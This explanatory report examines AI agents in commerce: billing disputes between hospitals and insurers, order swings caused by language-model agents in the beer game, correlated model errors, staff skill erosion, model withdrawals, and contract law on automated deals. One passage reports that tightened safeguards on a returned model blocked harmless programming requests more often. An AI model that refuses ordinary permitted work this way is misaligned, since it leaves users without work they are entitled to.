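American hospitals and health insurers already use AI on opposite sides of the same transactions. Hospitals bill insurers by diagnosis and generally earn more for patients with complicated conditions. They use AI to read medical records and suggest billing codes, while insurers use it to look for claims they can reduce or refuse. CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* cites a survey in which health systems spent about $1 billion on AI in 2025 and insurers about $50 million. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth hopes to save nearly $1 billion with AI in 2026, and the hospital company HCA about $400 million. Both sides can cut their office costs, but any extra payment a hospital wins comes from an insurer.

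The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding helped add $942 million to its members' costs from 2023 to 2025. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). An AI tool can find some of these diagnoses from a single laboratory value. The association found no matching change in patients' care. In an earlier study by the association, hospitals with the largest increases in recorded anaemia after childbirth did not give significantly more transfusions.

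DHInsights cautions that the earlier study suggests a link with AI but is not definitive. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. The hospitals' AI may also be finding real conditions that clerks used to miss, which would correct an old error that favoured insurers. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system itself.

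Insurers have responded in ways that can hurt even hospitals that don't use AI. Attendees at a January 2026 workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute heard that insurers were cutting reimbursement and "downcoding" (paying for a simpler case than the hospital billed) across the board. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* adds that insurers reportedly use AI to make some of these adjustments automatically. A hospital whose staff code carefully by hand could therefore lose money because other hospitals' software codes aggressively.

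Denials have also become more common. The share of providers who said that insurers denied at least a tenth of their claims rose from 30% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical Denials*. The article promotes a company that sells AI for appeals, and the figures do not show how much of the increase AI caused.

Many denials stand because nobody challenges them. Figures from the research group KFF, reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), show that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld their decision in 56% of those appeals and at least partly reversed it in the other 44%. Patients probably appeal the weakest denials, so the share of all denials that are mistaken is likely far below 44%. Still, AI makes it easier to appeal, which would correct some errors.

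AI also makes other messages cheaper to send. If it halves the cost of handling an appeal and hospitals file three times as many, the total cost rises by half. The workshop's participants worried about this pattern, though they reported lower costs for individual organisations. TechTarget found no evidence in the institute's report that the average cost per claim had fallen. *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse* (Shryock, 2026) describes "bot wars" in which the two sides exchange more messages without settling the clinical question.

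A wholesaler and its suppliers could have the same kind of contest over invoices, with one agent adding surcharges and another disputing them. It would probably be milder than the contest between hospitals and large insurers, which can seldom avoid each other. A wholesaler can drop a supplier that pads its bills, unless nobody else makes the part.

### How small changes in demand grow

Errors in quantity can spread further than errors in price, because one firm's order determines what its supplier orders next. Supply-chain researchers call the result the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in what customers buy becomes a large swing in orders further up the chain.

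Suppose builders usually buy 100 lengths of tube a week from the wholesaler, and then start buying 110. The wholesaler keeps three weeks' sales in stock or on order, so it orders 140 lengths: 110 to replace what it sold and 30 to raise its stock. Its distributor follows the same rule. It sees orders rise by 40, so it orders 260 lengths from the steel mill: 140 to replace what it sold and 120 to raise its stock. The following week, builders buy 110 again and the wholesaler orders 110. The distributor now thinks demand has fallen by 30 and orders only 20. The mill has received orders for 260 and then 20, although builders' purchases rose only once, by 10%.

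Firms can soften these swings by reacting to only part of each change. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, use a simplified model in which θ is the number of weeks of demand a firm covers and λ is the weight it gives to the latest week in its forecast. Each firm then multiplies the variance of orders by at least

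1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.6 at each firm. After four firms, it is at least 46 times as large, so a typical swing is almost seven times as large. Random variation in an AI agent's own decisions grows in the same way, even if customers buy the same amount every week.

### Language models in the beer game

Long and colleagues tested this with the beer distribution game, which business schools have used for decades. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much beer to order each week. They cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Deliveries take about two weeks. Each unsold case costs $0.50 a week to store, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The researchers gave all four roles to AI agents and compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

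Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207, compared with $2,142 for agents on GPT-5 mini. The best configuration, which used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, cost 80% less than the students. But a few very bad games raised the students' average. Of the 11 teams included, seven spent less than GPT-5 mini's average, and the median team spent $1,735. People can lose control of a supply chain too. One team spent $208,920, and the researchers left it out of the average.

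The agents' results varied a lot even when nothing else changed. In 30 identical 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average, and reached $8,644 in the worst game. With the Qwen model, the retailer's orders varied little between games, but the factory's varied widely. This also happened when customers bought four cases every week, so the variation must have come from the agents. Long and colleagues call this effect "agent bullwhip".

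Asking the model the same question 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. The researchers conclude that repeated sampling cannot remove the model's systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring beer already on its way.

A budget cap of twice total customer demand worked better, cutting the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. The cap also protected the other firms, because it kept the agent from panic-buying and sending its supplier a false signal about demand.

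When the researchers trained one shared model on the costs of all four firms, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952. But when they trained a separate agent for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a reason to doubt that a firm's errors in quantity affect only that firm. A wholesaler could train its agent to lower its own costs and still raise its suppliers' costs, which do not appear in the wholesaler's accounts.

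Real firms can call each other and have many customers whose orders partly offset, so most wholesalers would probably cause smaller swings than those in the game. The game also covers only the case where every firm in the chain hands its ordering to AI, which hardly any chain has done.

### Many firms on the same model

If several firms use a model with the same flaw, they can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 wholesalers buy from one mill, and each wholesaler's AI agent has a 1% chance of ordering far too much on a given day. If the agents err independently, the mill receives about one bad order a day and will almost never receive ten. If they always err together, all 100 wholesalers order too much on about one day in 100, and the mill receives no bad orders on the other days. Each wholesaler has the same 1% error rate in both cases, so it has little reason to pay extra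 for a less common model. The mill bears most of the added risk, and it may not know which models its customers use.

The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many financial firms to misestimate the same risks. That October, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published a report on firms' reliance on a few outside providers. According to A-Team Insight, the board recommended watching for common data or pre-trained models that could cause herd behaviour. Orrick (2026) reports that the board's June 2026 consultation lists supply-chain concentration among the risks financial firms should manage when they buy AI.

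Regulators have not reported errors spreading from one firm to its trading partners through AI agents. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that pose a systemic risk, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Cyberattacks have since become the most immediate worry. In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) also stressed the resilience of common service providers. Customers would at least notice an outage at one of these providers.

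The mill's bad day is also an extreme case. Wholesalers' agents have different instructions, stocks and budgets, and in the beer game the same model sometimes made different decisions in identical situations. Agents that share a model would therefore make only some of the same errors, though nobody seems to have measured how much their errors overlap in purchasing.

### What keeps errors from spreading

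People who think the danger is small can point to several obstacles to a chain reaction in trade between firms. If contracts had fixed prices for a quarter at a time, firms could have repriced only four times a year, and the Amazon spiral would have taken 13 years. Inventory absorbs late deliveries, and different suppliers respond differently to the same event. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, mixing different kinds of pricing agents greatly reduced the rise in prices. Some large errors mostly hurt the firm that makes them, as Knight Capital's did.

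Human delays help in some cases and do harm in others. A person who approves every price change once a week would probably stop a price spiral early. But slow approval of orders lengthens the time that stocks have to cover, which worsens the bullwhip effect. In the simplified model, if faster processing cuts that time from three weeks to two, a swing in orders that passes through four firms grows about fourfold instead of sevenfold. An agent that confirms orders within minutes could make a supply chain steadier, provided it makes few mistakes.

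Automated partners can also share information that people would pass on late or not at all. When Long and colleagues told every agent what customers were buying that week, GPT-5 mini's costs fell by 18%. But *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that when agents using the older GPT-4 shared information about their inventories, the retailer and wholesaler ordered more steadily, while the distributor's and factory's orders still swung widely.

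A supplier's agent could catch the wholesaler's mistakes too. If the wholesaler usually buys 1,000 lengths of tube and suddenly orders 10,000, the supplier's agent can ask whether the figure is right before it confirms. But an agent that the supplier judges by sales has a reason to accept the order without asking, even though a customer who cannot use the steel may refuse to pay for it. The supplier can instead set a hard limit that holds any order above twice the customer's usual volume until a person has called to check. The hold has to apply before the supplier's purchasing agent sees the order, or that agent may buy the raw material before anyone has checked.

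## Can a firm take the work back from the AI?

When a supplier phones a wholesaler to check a suspiciously large order, it needs to reach someone who knows whether the order is right. If an AI agent has done the ordering for years, the wholesaler may no longer have anyone who knows. A firm in this position usually finds out how much it depends on the agent when the agent stops working.

While the system works, orders go out and the shelves stay full whether or not the department could do the job by hand. No report shows the skill the firm has lost, though the wages it has saved appear in the budget.

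To carry on by hand, the wholesaler would need:

- **People who know the task**, such as a buyer who can tell whether a quote includes freight and whether $104 a length is a fair price.
- **Current records outside the system**, including open orders, contract prices and changes that suppliers have agreed to.
- **Supplier contacts**, meaning a named person at each supplier and not just the address the agent writes to.
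- **Authority to sign**, since the firm may have cancelled its buyers' spending limits and bank permissions when the agent took over.
- **Enough hours** to do the work.

The firm can restore a buyer's spending limit in an afternoon and hire temporary staff within weeks. Lost knowledge takes much longer to replace.

### The accountants who forgot fixed assets

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. The firm kept clients' fixed-asset records, which track how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. In that country, the loss of value in a company's accounts can differ from that in its tax return. These differences build up over the years and are very hard to trace later if nobody keeps track of them.

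In 2008 AccComp bought specialist software that did these calculations and produced finished tax reports. Questions from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. Over time, the accountants stopped examining the reports before submitting them, although they were still legally responsible for them. When the tax office did ask about something, one accountant pasted in the answer the software suggested.

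In 2015 managers decided to replace the software with a single system for all accounting. They did not realise how much their staff relied on the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The employee responsible for keeping everyone up to date on the rules disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why AccComp's figures did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of figures. The old software had always done this, and some of the accountants had not known it was necessary. AccComp had to call in the old vendor's consultants to correct the reports.

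The researchers came across the case by accident. They were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in November 2016 when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the software. The study grew to 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the software vendor. The researchers used these interviews to build a model with four feedback loops.

| Loop | How it works |
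|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Careful work builds skill, which makes the task easier |
| Reliance | Software takes over the task, which makes it easier at once |
| Individual skill erosion | An accountant who trusts the software pays less attention and loses skill, so the task becomes harder to do without it |
| Organisational skill erosion | The firm sees good results and stops enforcing training, so its staff lose more skill |

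Software makes a task easier on the first day, while careful work takes a long time to do so. A busy accountant would understandably choose the software, and her manager would understandably approve.

As precautions, AccComp had an in-house expert who attended outside courses and trained the others, and software that could explain its calculations. These may have made the firm feel safer than it was. The accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled that she often stopped listening during internal training because the rules were already built into the software. Managers encouraged people to attend the outside courses but did not require it, and they never tested anyone's skills. They could see that the reports were correct, but could conclude from this only that the software was good.

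The accountants tried to recover their skills by working backwards from old client records and studying the software's manual. AccComp made training compulsory and had staff write instructions for future use. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

This is a single case, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves. The researchers relied on what people remembered and did not measure skill directly. Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived, so part of the problem was that they had never learned the harder cases. Buyers hired after a wholesaler's agent takes over will probably not learn the harder cases either.

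AccComp's software was also not an AI agent, and purchasing differs from tax accounting. Many purchases are simple reorders, which a buyer could quickly relearn to handle. But AccComp learned that something was wrong from the tax office and its clients, and a supplier has no reason to tell a wholesaler that its buyers have forgotten how to negotiate.

### The Change Healthcare outage

A firm can also depend on a system that belongs to another company. Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims and payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. On 21 February 2024, a ransomware group encrypted much of its system. Although AI error didn't cause the outage, hospitals suddenly had to do automated work some other way, as a firm would if its AI purchasing agent stopped.

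Nearly 1,000 hospitals responded to a survey that the American Hospital Association (2024) ran between 9 and 12 March. Of these, 94% reported a financial impact and more than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow. Nearly 60% of the hospitals with cash-flow problems put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. A hospital losing $1 million a day would have been $20 million short by the end of the survey, 20 days after the attack.

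Most hospitals found workarounds, but they took a lot of work. Fierce Healthcare reports that 81% of hospitals found the workarounds only somewhat successful and 11% did not find them successful. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Significantly Disrupts Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances*, 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch clearinghouses.

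The figures may overstate the average harm, because hospitals in trouble had more reason to respond and the association wanted help for its members. Even if every hospital that didn't respond had no trouble, there were still hundreds that could not easily replace one company.

The American Hospital Association later wrote that every hospital in the country felt the attack on Change Healthcare directly or indirectly. The impact varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its reliance on Change Healthcare and whether it had other vendors. A wholesaler that uses no AI could be in a similar position. If its main supplier lets an AI agent handle all orders and that agent stops working, nobody at the supplier may be able to confirm a delivery.

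### When an AI supplier withdraws a model

An AI agent can also stop working because the company that supplies its model withdraws the model, sometimes without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using the model. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

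The suspension probably did little harm to purchasing departments, because few firms would have built anything important on a three-day-old model, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. If the same order had come a year after release, it could have stopped thousands of agents. An analyst quoted in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that renting a model from several cloud providers does not protect a firm against a restriction on the model's maker.

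The model also behaved differently when it returned, because Anthropic had tightened its safeguards. These now blocked harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A firm that switched its agent back on would therefore have needed to test it again.

In other cases, the supplier gives notice before withdrawing its models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, and said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service.

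The cutoff never happened. OpenAI first extended access past November, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept access to OpenAI's models and gained newer ones, under stricter rules on how it could use them.

Firms that used Cursor had no part in the dispute, but for three months they had to plan for losing OpenAI's models. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists functions this would not have restored, including automations and background agents. A wholesaler whose purchasing software runs on another company's model faces the same risk, and may not know which model the software uses.

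Suppliers also routinely retire old models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that programs that still call these models will get an error, and that versions a customer has trained on its own data will stop working the same day. The replacement OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini also costs more, at $1 instead of $0.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read, and $5 instead of $2 per million written.

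If requests to a retired model return an error, the firm at least knows that something has changed. But on 1 December, Google began automatically sending requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). An agent built on one of the older models keeps working, but its answers and costs may change.

### Five buyers and 1,000 orders

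Whether a firm could return to manual work is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a distributor once had 20 buyers who handled 1,000 orders a day, or 50 each. It then gave the work to an AI agent and kept five buyers. If the agent stops, they can clear

5 × 50 = 250 orders a day

The other 750 wait. An outage as long as Fable 5's suspension would cover 13 working days and leave a backlog of 9,750 orders.

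Even 250 orders is optimistic, because the five buyers would each have to work as fast as buyers did when there were 20. If they work at half that speed because they are out of practice, they will process 125. They also have other duties now, which stop while they process orders.

The distributor can do better if it decides in advance what to skip. A buyer who handles 50 orders in an eight-hour day spends just under ten minutes on each. Repeating the last order at the last agreed price, without negotiating, might take four minutes, so the distributor's five buyers could clear 600 orders a day. The distributor would pay a little too much on some orders for a few weeks, but this is probably cheaper than running out of stock. The plan works only if the buyers can still see the last order and the last price.

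### Exit plans and drills

Financial firms in the European Union must plan for this by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms. A firm that uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the service without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients.

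The act also requires the firm to document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another provider or back in-house. Its contract must include a transition period in which the old provider keeps the service running. The firm must also test its wider plans for technology failures at least once a year.

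These rules do not bind a steel wholesaler, but it could copy most of them. The transition period is the least reliable part, because a contract cannot require an AI supplier to keep running a model that a government has ordered it to restrict. The act does not require a firm to be able to do the work by hand, since moving to another provider counts as an exit.

A drill shows whether an exit plan would work. The distributor could switch off its agent for one product group for a day and have buyers place the orders using only the records kept outside the system. It would learn how many orders they can clear and find problems such as a missing price list or a buyer whose spending limit has lapsed. If five buyers cost $50 an hour each, an eight-hour drill would cost $2,000 in wages, and some orders would be late.

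A one-day drill misses problems that take longer to appear, such as records going out of date, so the distributor should sometimes run a week-long drill. It can also give its buyers regular practice by having them negotiate a random sample of purchases, and it can check the agent's prices against the ones they get. How much practice they need is unclear. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave the question of how to prevent skill loss to future research.

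### Idle buyers or a second AI

Keeping people in reserve is expensive, and some skills are no longer worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that maintaining obsolete skills uses resources and can stop people from learning more useful ones.

The distributor would spend $1.2 million a year to keep the 15 buyers it no longer needs, at $80,000 each. If the agent stopped for 13 working days once every five years and each delayed order cost $50, the backlog of 9,750 orders would cost about $490,000 per outage, or just under $100,000 a year. The extra buyers would cost 12 times as much as the delays they prevent. A second AI supplier at $40,000 a year would be worth paying for even if it could handle only half of the backlog.

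Cursor shows the advantage of having several suppliers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised to increase the computing power behind its models in Cursor. A firm can also run an openly available model on its own servers, where no supplier can retire it.

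For most outages, a second AI is therefore a better reserve than idle staff. But the firm has to connect it and test it on past orders beforehand, or it may find switching as hard as the hospitals did. The second AI should also come from a different model maker, and the firm must keep its records where both systems can read them.

A second AI is much less useful if the distributor wants to take the work back because it suspects its agent is making bad deals. Somebody then has to judge whether the replacement's deals are better. Five buyers are enough for that if they have negotiated some purchases themselves in the past year.

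## Who bears the loss, and who must check?

A firm that takes its purchasing back from an AI agent still has to honour the contracts the agent has made. Under a rule lawyers call attribution, the law treats an automated system's offers and acceptances as those of the firm that uses it, even if nobody there knew about them. The firm therefore bears the loss from a bad deal unless it can undo the contract or recover the money from someone else. Both are difficult. Few laws require an ordinary firm to check the deals its agent makes.

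### Contracts that no person has read

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model text. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as it appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or agreed. The drafters' commentary gives the example of a computer that orders goods when it receives certain stock data. The order is treated as the firm's own, as if an employee had typed it.

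Section 10 covers only errors that occur as messages pass between the parties. In one of the commentary's examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets and its own system changes the number to 1,000. If the two firms had agreed on a procedure that would have caught the change, and only one of them followed it, that firm can avoid being bound by the faulty message. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can also withdraw if the agent gave no chance to correct it. That person must report the mistake promptly, return any goods and not have benefited from them. The ordinary law of mistake and the contract govern all other errors.

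These rules give firms more protection against human errors than against software errors. Suppose a supplier's clerk types $10 a length instead of $100 into a form run by the wholesaler's software agent. If the form has no confirmation step, the clerk can probably get her firm out of the deal, and the wholesaler cannot remove this protection by contract. If the agent mistakenly offers $1,000 instead of $100, the wholesaler has no matching right to get out.

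### The UN's model law

The United Nations' commission on trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the Model Law, two parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, article 7 attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. The official guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own and starts from the principle that whoever uses one in trade bears the risk of its output.

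Article 8 softens this principle. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The firm that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

If the wholesaler has bought 1,000 lengths of tube every month for five years and its agent orders 10,000, both conditions are probably met. If the agent agrees to $104 a length when it could have got $100, neither condition is met. According to the guide, an action counts as unexpected if the firm would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms, had it known. Article 8 could therefore undo an absurd deal but not a slightly bad one, and slightly bad deals cause most of the losses that a firm fails to notice.

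Article 8 is also optional, both for countries that adopt the model law and for firms, which can agree to exclude it. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt it and UNCITRAL's other recent model laws. It is not clear that any country has enacted the UNCITRAL model law yet. For now, article 8 is more useful to firms as a clause to copy into their contracts than as a way to predict what a court would do.

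### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The best-known ruling on a mistake between two automated systems is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, along with a program that used prices from other exchanges to place buy and sell orders on Quoine's, so that customers always had someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of such trades on the exchange.

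Quoine relied on one program to keep its ether and bitcoin market going. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The setting that would have triggered an alarm was switched off, and Quoine did not notice that the program had stopped. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining orders.

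By the night of 19 April, the few prices left on the exchange were far from normal. Using those prices, Quoine's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, without contacting them first.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was also running unattended. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so it would keep working if it found too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 3,080 more than the market rate would have brought. One customer paid about 3,000 bitcoin but owned only 13.5, because Quoine's software did not check whether customers could cover such purchases.

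At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and returned the coins to their previous owners. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine cited a risk notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the customers' mistake made the trades invalid.

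### The majority's test

Four of the five appeal judges ruled for B2C2. Under Singapore's common law, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knew of it. Both sides' programs had done what they were written to do, and the majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term.

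The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake.

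Boonen had not, and the trial judge had accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had lowered the fallback price from 50 bitcoin to 10. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades. B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it, and the appeal did not settle the amount of damages.

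Quoine had wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so judges should not give them one afterwards.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a fundamental error. B2C2's own email showed that it had recognised such an error at once.

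Mance would have allowed the reversal under equity, the part of the law that gives judges more room to consider fairness. A court could still refuse to reverse the trades if, for example, B2C2 had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the same thing could happen to a careful exchange if a mouse ate through a cable.

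Mance also objected that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet, because few programmers could know in advance that every acceptance of a price would be a mistake. The test also favours programmers who give little thought to such cases. Boonen, for example, had not considered in any detail when someone might accept his price.

Under the majority's approach, a trading firm can be more certain that its purchases will stand, which matters because it may resell them within seconds. A price that looks absurd in the morning could have been real during an overnight crash. But no crash had occurred here, and Mance's answer seems fairer when the price was 250 times the market rate. His test would be much harder to apply to a price 50% above the market, and it would not help a wholesaler that paid 5% too much.

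### When nobody wrote the terms

The majority tied its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself. With an agent built on a language model, nobody chooses the exact price in advance, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine. The model's developer knows nothing about the steel order, and the vendor that built the agent may never see it. The purchasing manager wrote the instructions but cannot predict the agent's messages.

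The manager is probably the best candidate, because the majority also counted what the person running an algorithm learned before the contract was formed. Suppose a supplier's agent mistakenly quotes $10 a length instead of $100, and the wholesaler's agent accepts 10,000 lengths, so the supplier stands to lose $900,000. If the manager had told the agent to accept obvious pricing errors before anyone corrected them, the supplier would have a strong case. But if the manager had only asked for the lowest price, nobody at the wholesaler would have known about the mistake, and the supplier would probably lose under the majority's test. It would probably win under Mance's test or article 8, because any steel buyer would recognise the error.

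The agent's records could complicate this, because the agent might log that the price looks like a typing error before it accepts. A court might count this as the wholesaler's knowledge, much as it would if an employee had written it. But if the agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge that a court could attribute to the wholesaler. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind in such cases, but left the question to judges.

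Whether a program is "deterministic" is also a poor dividing line. A developer can make a language model give nearly the same reply to the same message every time without knowing beforehand what that reply will be. Boonen's knowledge mattered because he had picked the price, not because his program was predictable.

### European laws that protect people

Most deals between firms fall outside European law's well-known safeguards against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a "data subject" the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention. The GDPR defines a data subject as a natural person, which excludes companies. If a wholesaler's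 software drops a steel company as a supplier, the company has no right under article 22 to have a person reconsider.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. That entry does not cover software that decides how much credit to give a limited company, and the list has no entry for negotiating with suppliers or approving invoices.

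Some small businesses are protected, because a sole trader is a natural person. If a wholesaler's software refuses credit to a self-employed plumber, both laws could apply. If the plumber trades through a company, the laws probably don't apply unless the software also scores the plumber personally.

The gap matters because the AI Act addresses overreliance directly. Its article on human oversight requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. This duty would be useful for makers of purchasing agents, but it does not apply to them. Even for the listed uses, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028.

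### Duties in finance, company law and audit

Financial firms have more specific duties. The market access rule requires American brokers to keep automatic limits, and EU law imposes limits and tests on firms that trade by algorithm. The main guidance for American banks on computer models used to be SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that called for independent validation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

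The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI from its new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has guidance on validating a statistical model that estimates loan losses, but not on validating an agent that negotiates with the bank's suppliers. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

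KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents. As of 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

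Company law also applies to the wholesaler, but only in general terms. After the collapse of Barings Bank, where one trader had hidden huge losses, an English court held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise how others carry it out. The same reasoning should apply to a task delegated to software. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them. Shareholders who sue over a breach of this duty rarely win, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

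American securities law requires listed companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions are carried out as management authorised and recorded properly. Managers must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. An auditor who learned that approvers accepted every order without checking it might well report a weakness.

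The table shows how far each duty extends to the wholesaler's purchases of steel.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it cover the steel orders? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 22 | Firms that make automated decisions about people | No, unless the supplier is a sole trader |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users of listed systems | No |
| US guidance on models | Mainly large banks | No |
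| Market access rule | US brokers | No |
| Directors' duty to supervise | Directors of any company | Yes, in general terms |
| US rules on accounting controls | Listed companies | Only if the wholesaler is listed |

Even where a rule applies, it is a poor safeguard against bad bargains. If the agent acts within its authority, pays $104 for steel it could have bought for $100, and books the purchase correctly, the accounting controls have worked. An auditor checks that the books correctly record the $104 the firm paid, but has no duty to find out whether another negotiator would have paid less.

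### What the AI supplier will pay

A firm that loses money through its AI agent may try to recover the loss from the vendor. The model law leaves such claims to other law, which in practice means the contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. AI vendors often promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not help a customer whose agent agreed to a bad price.

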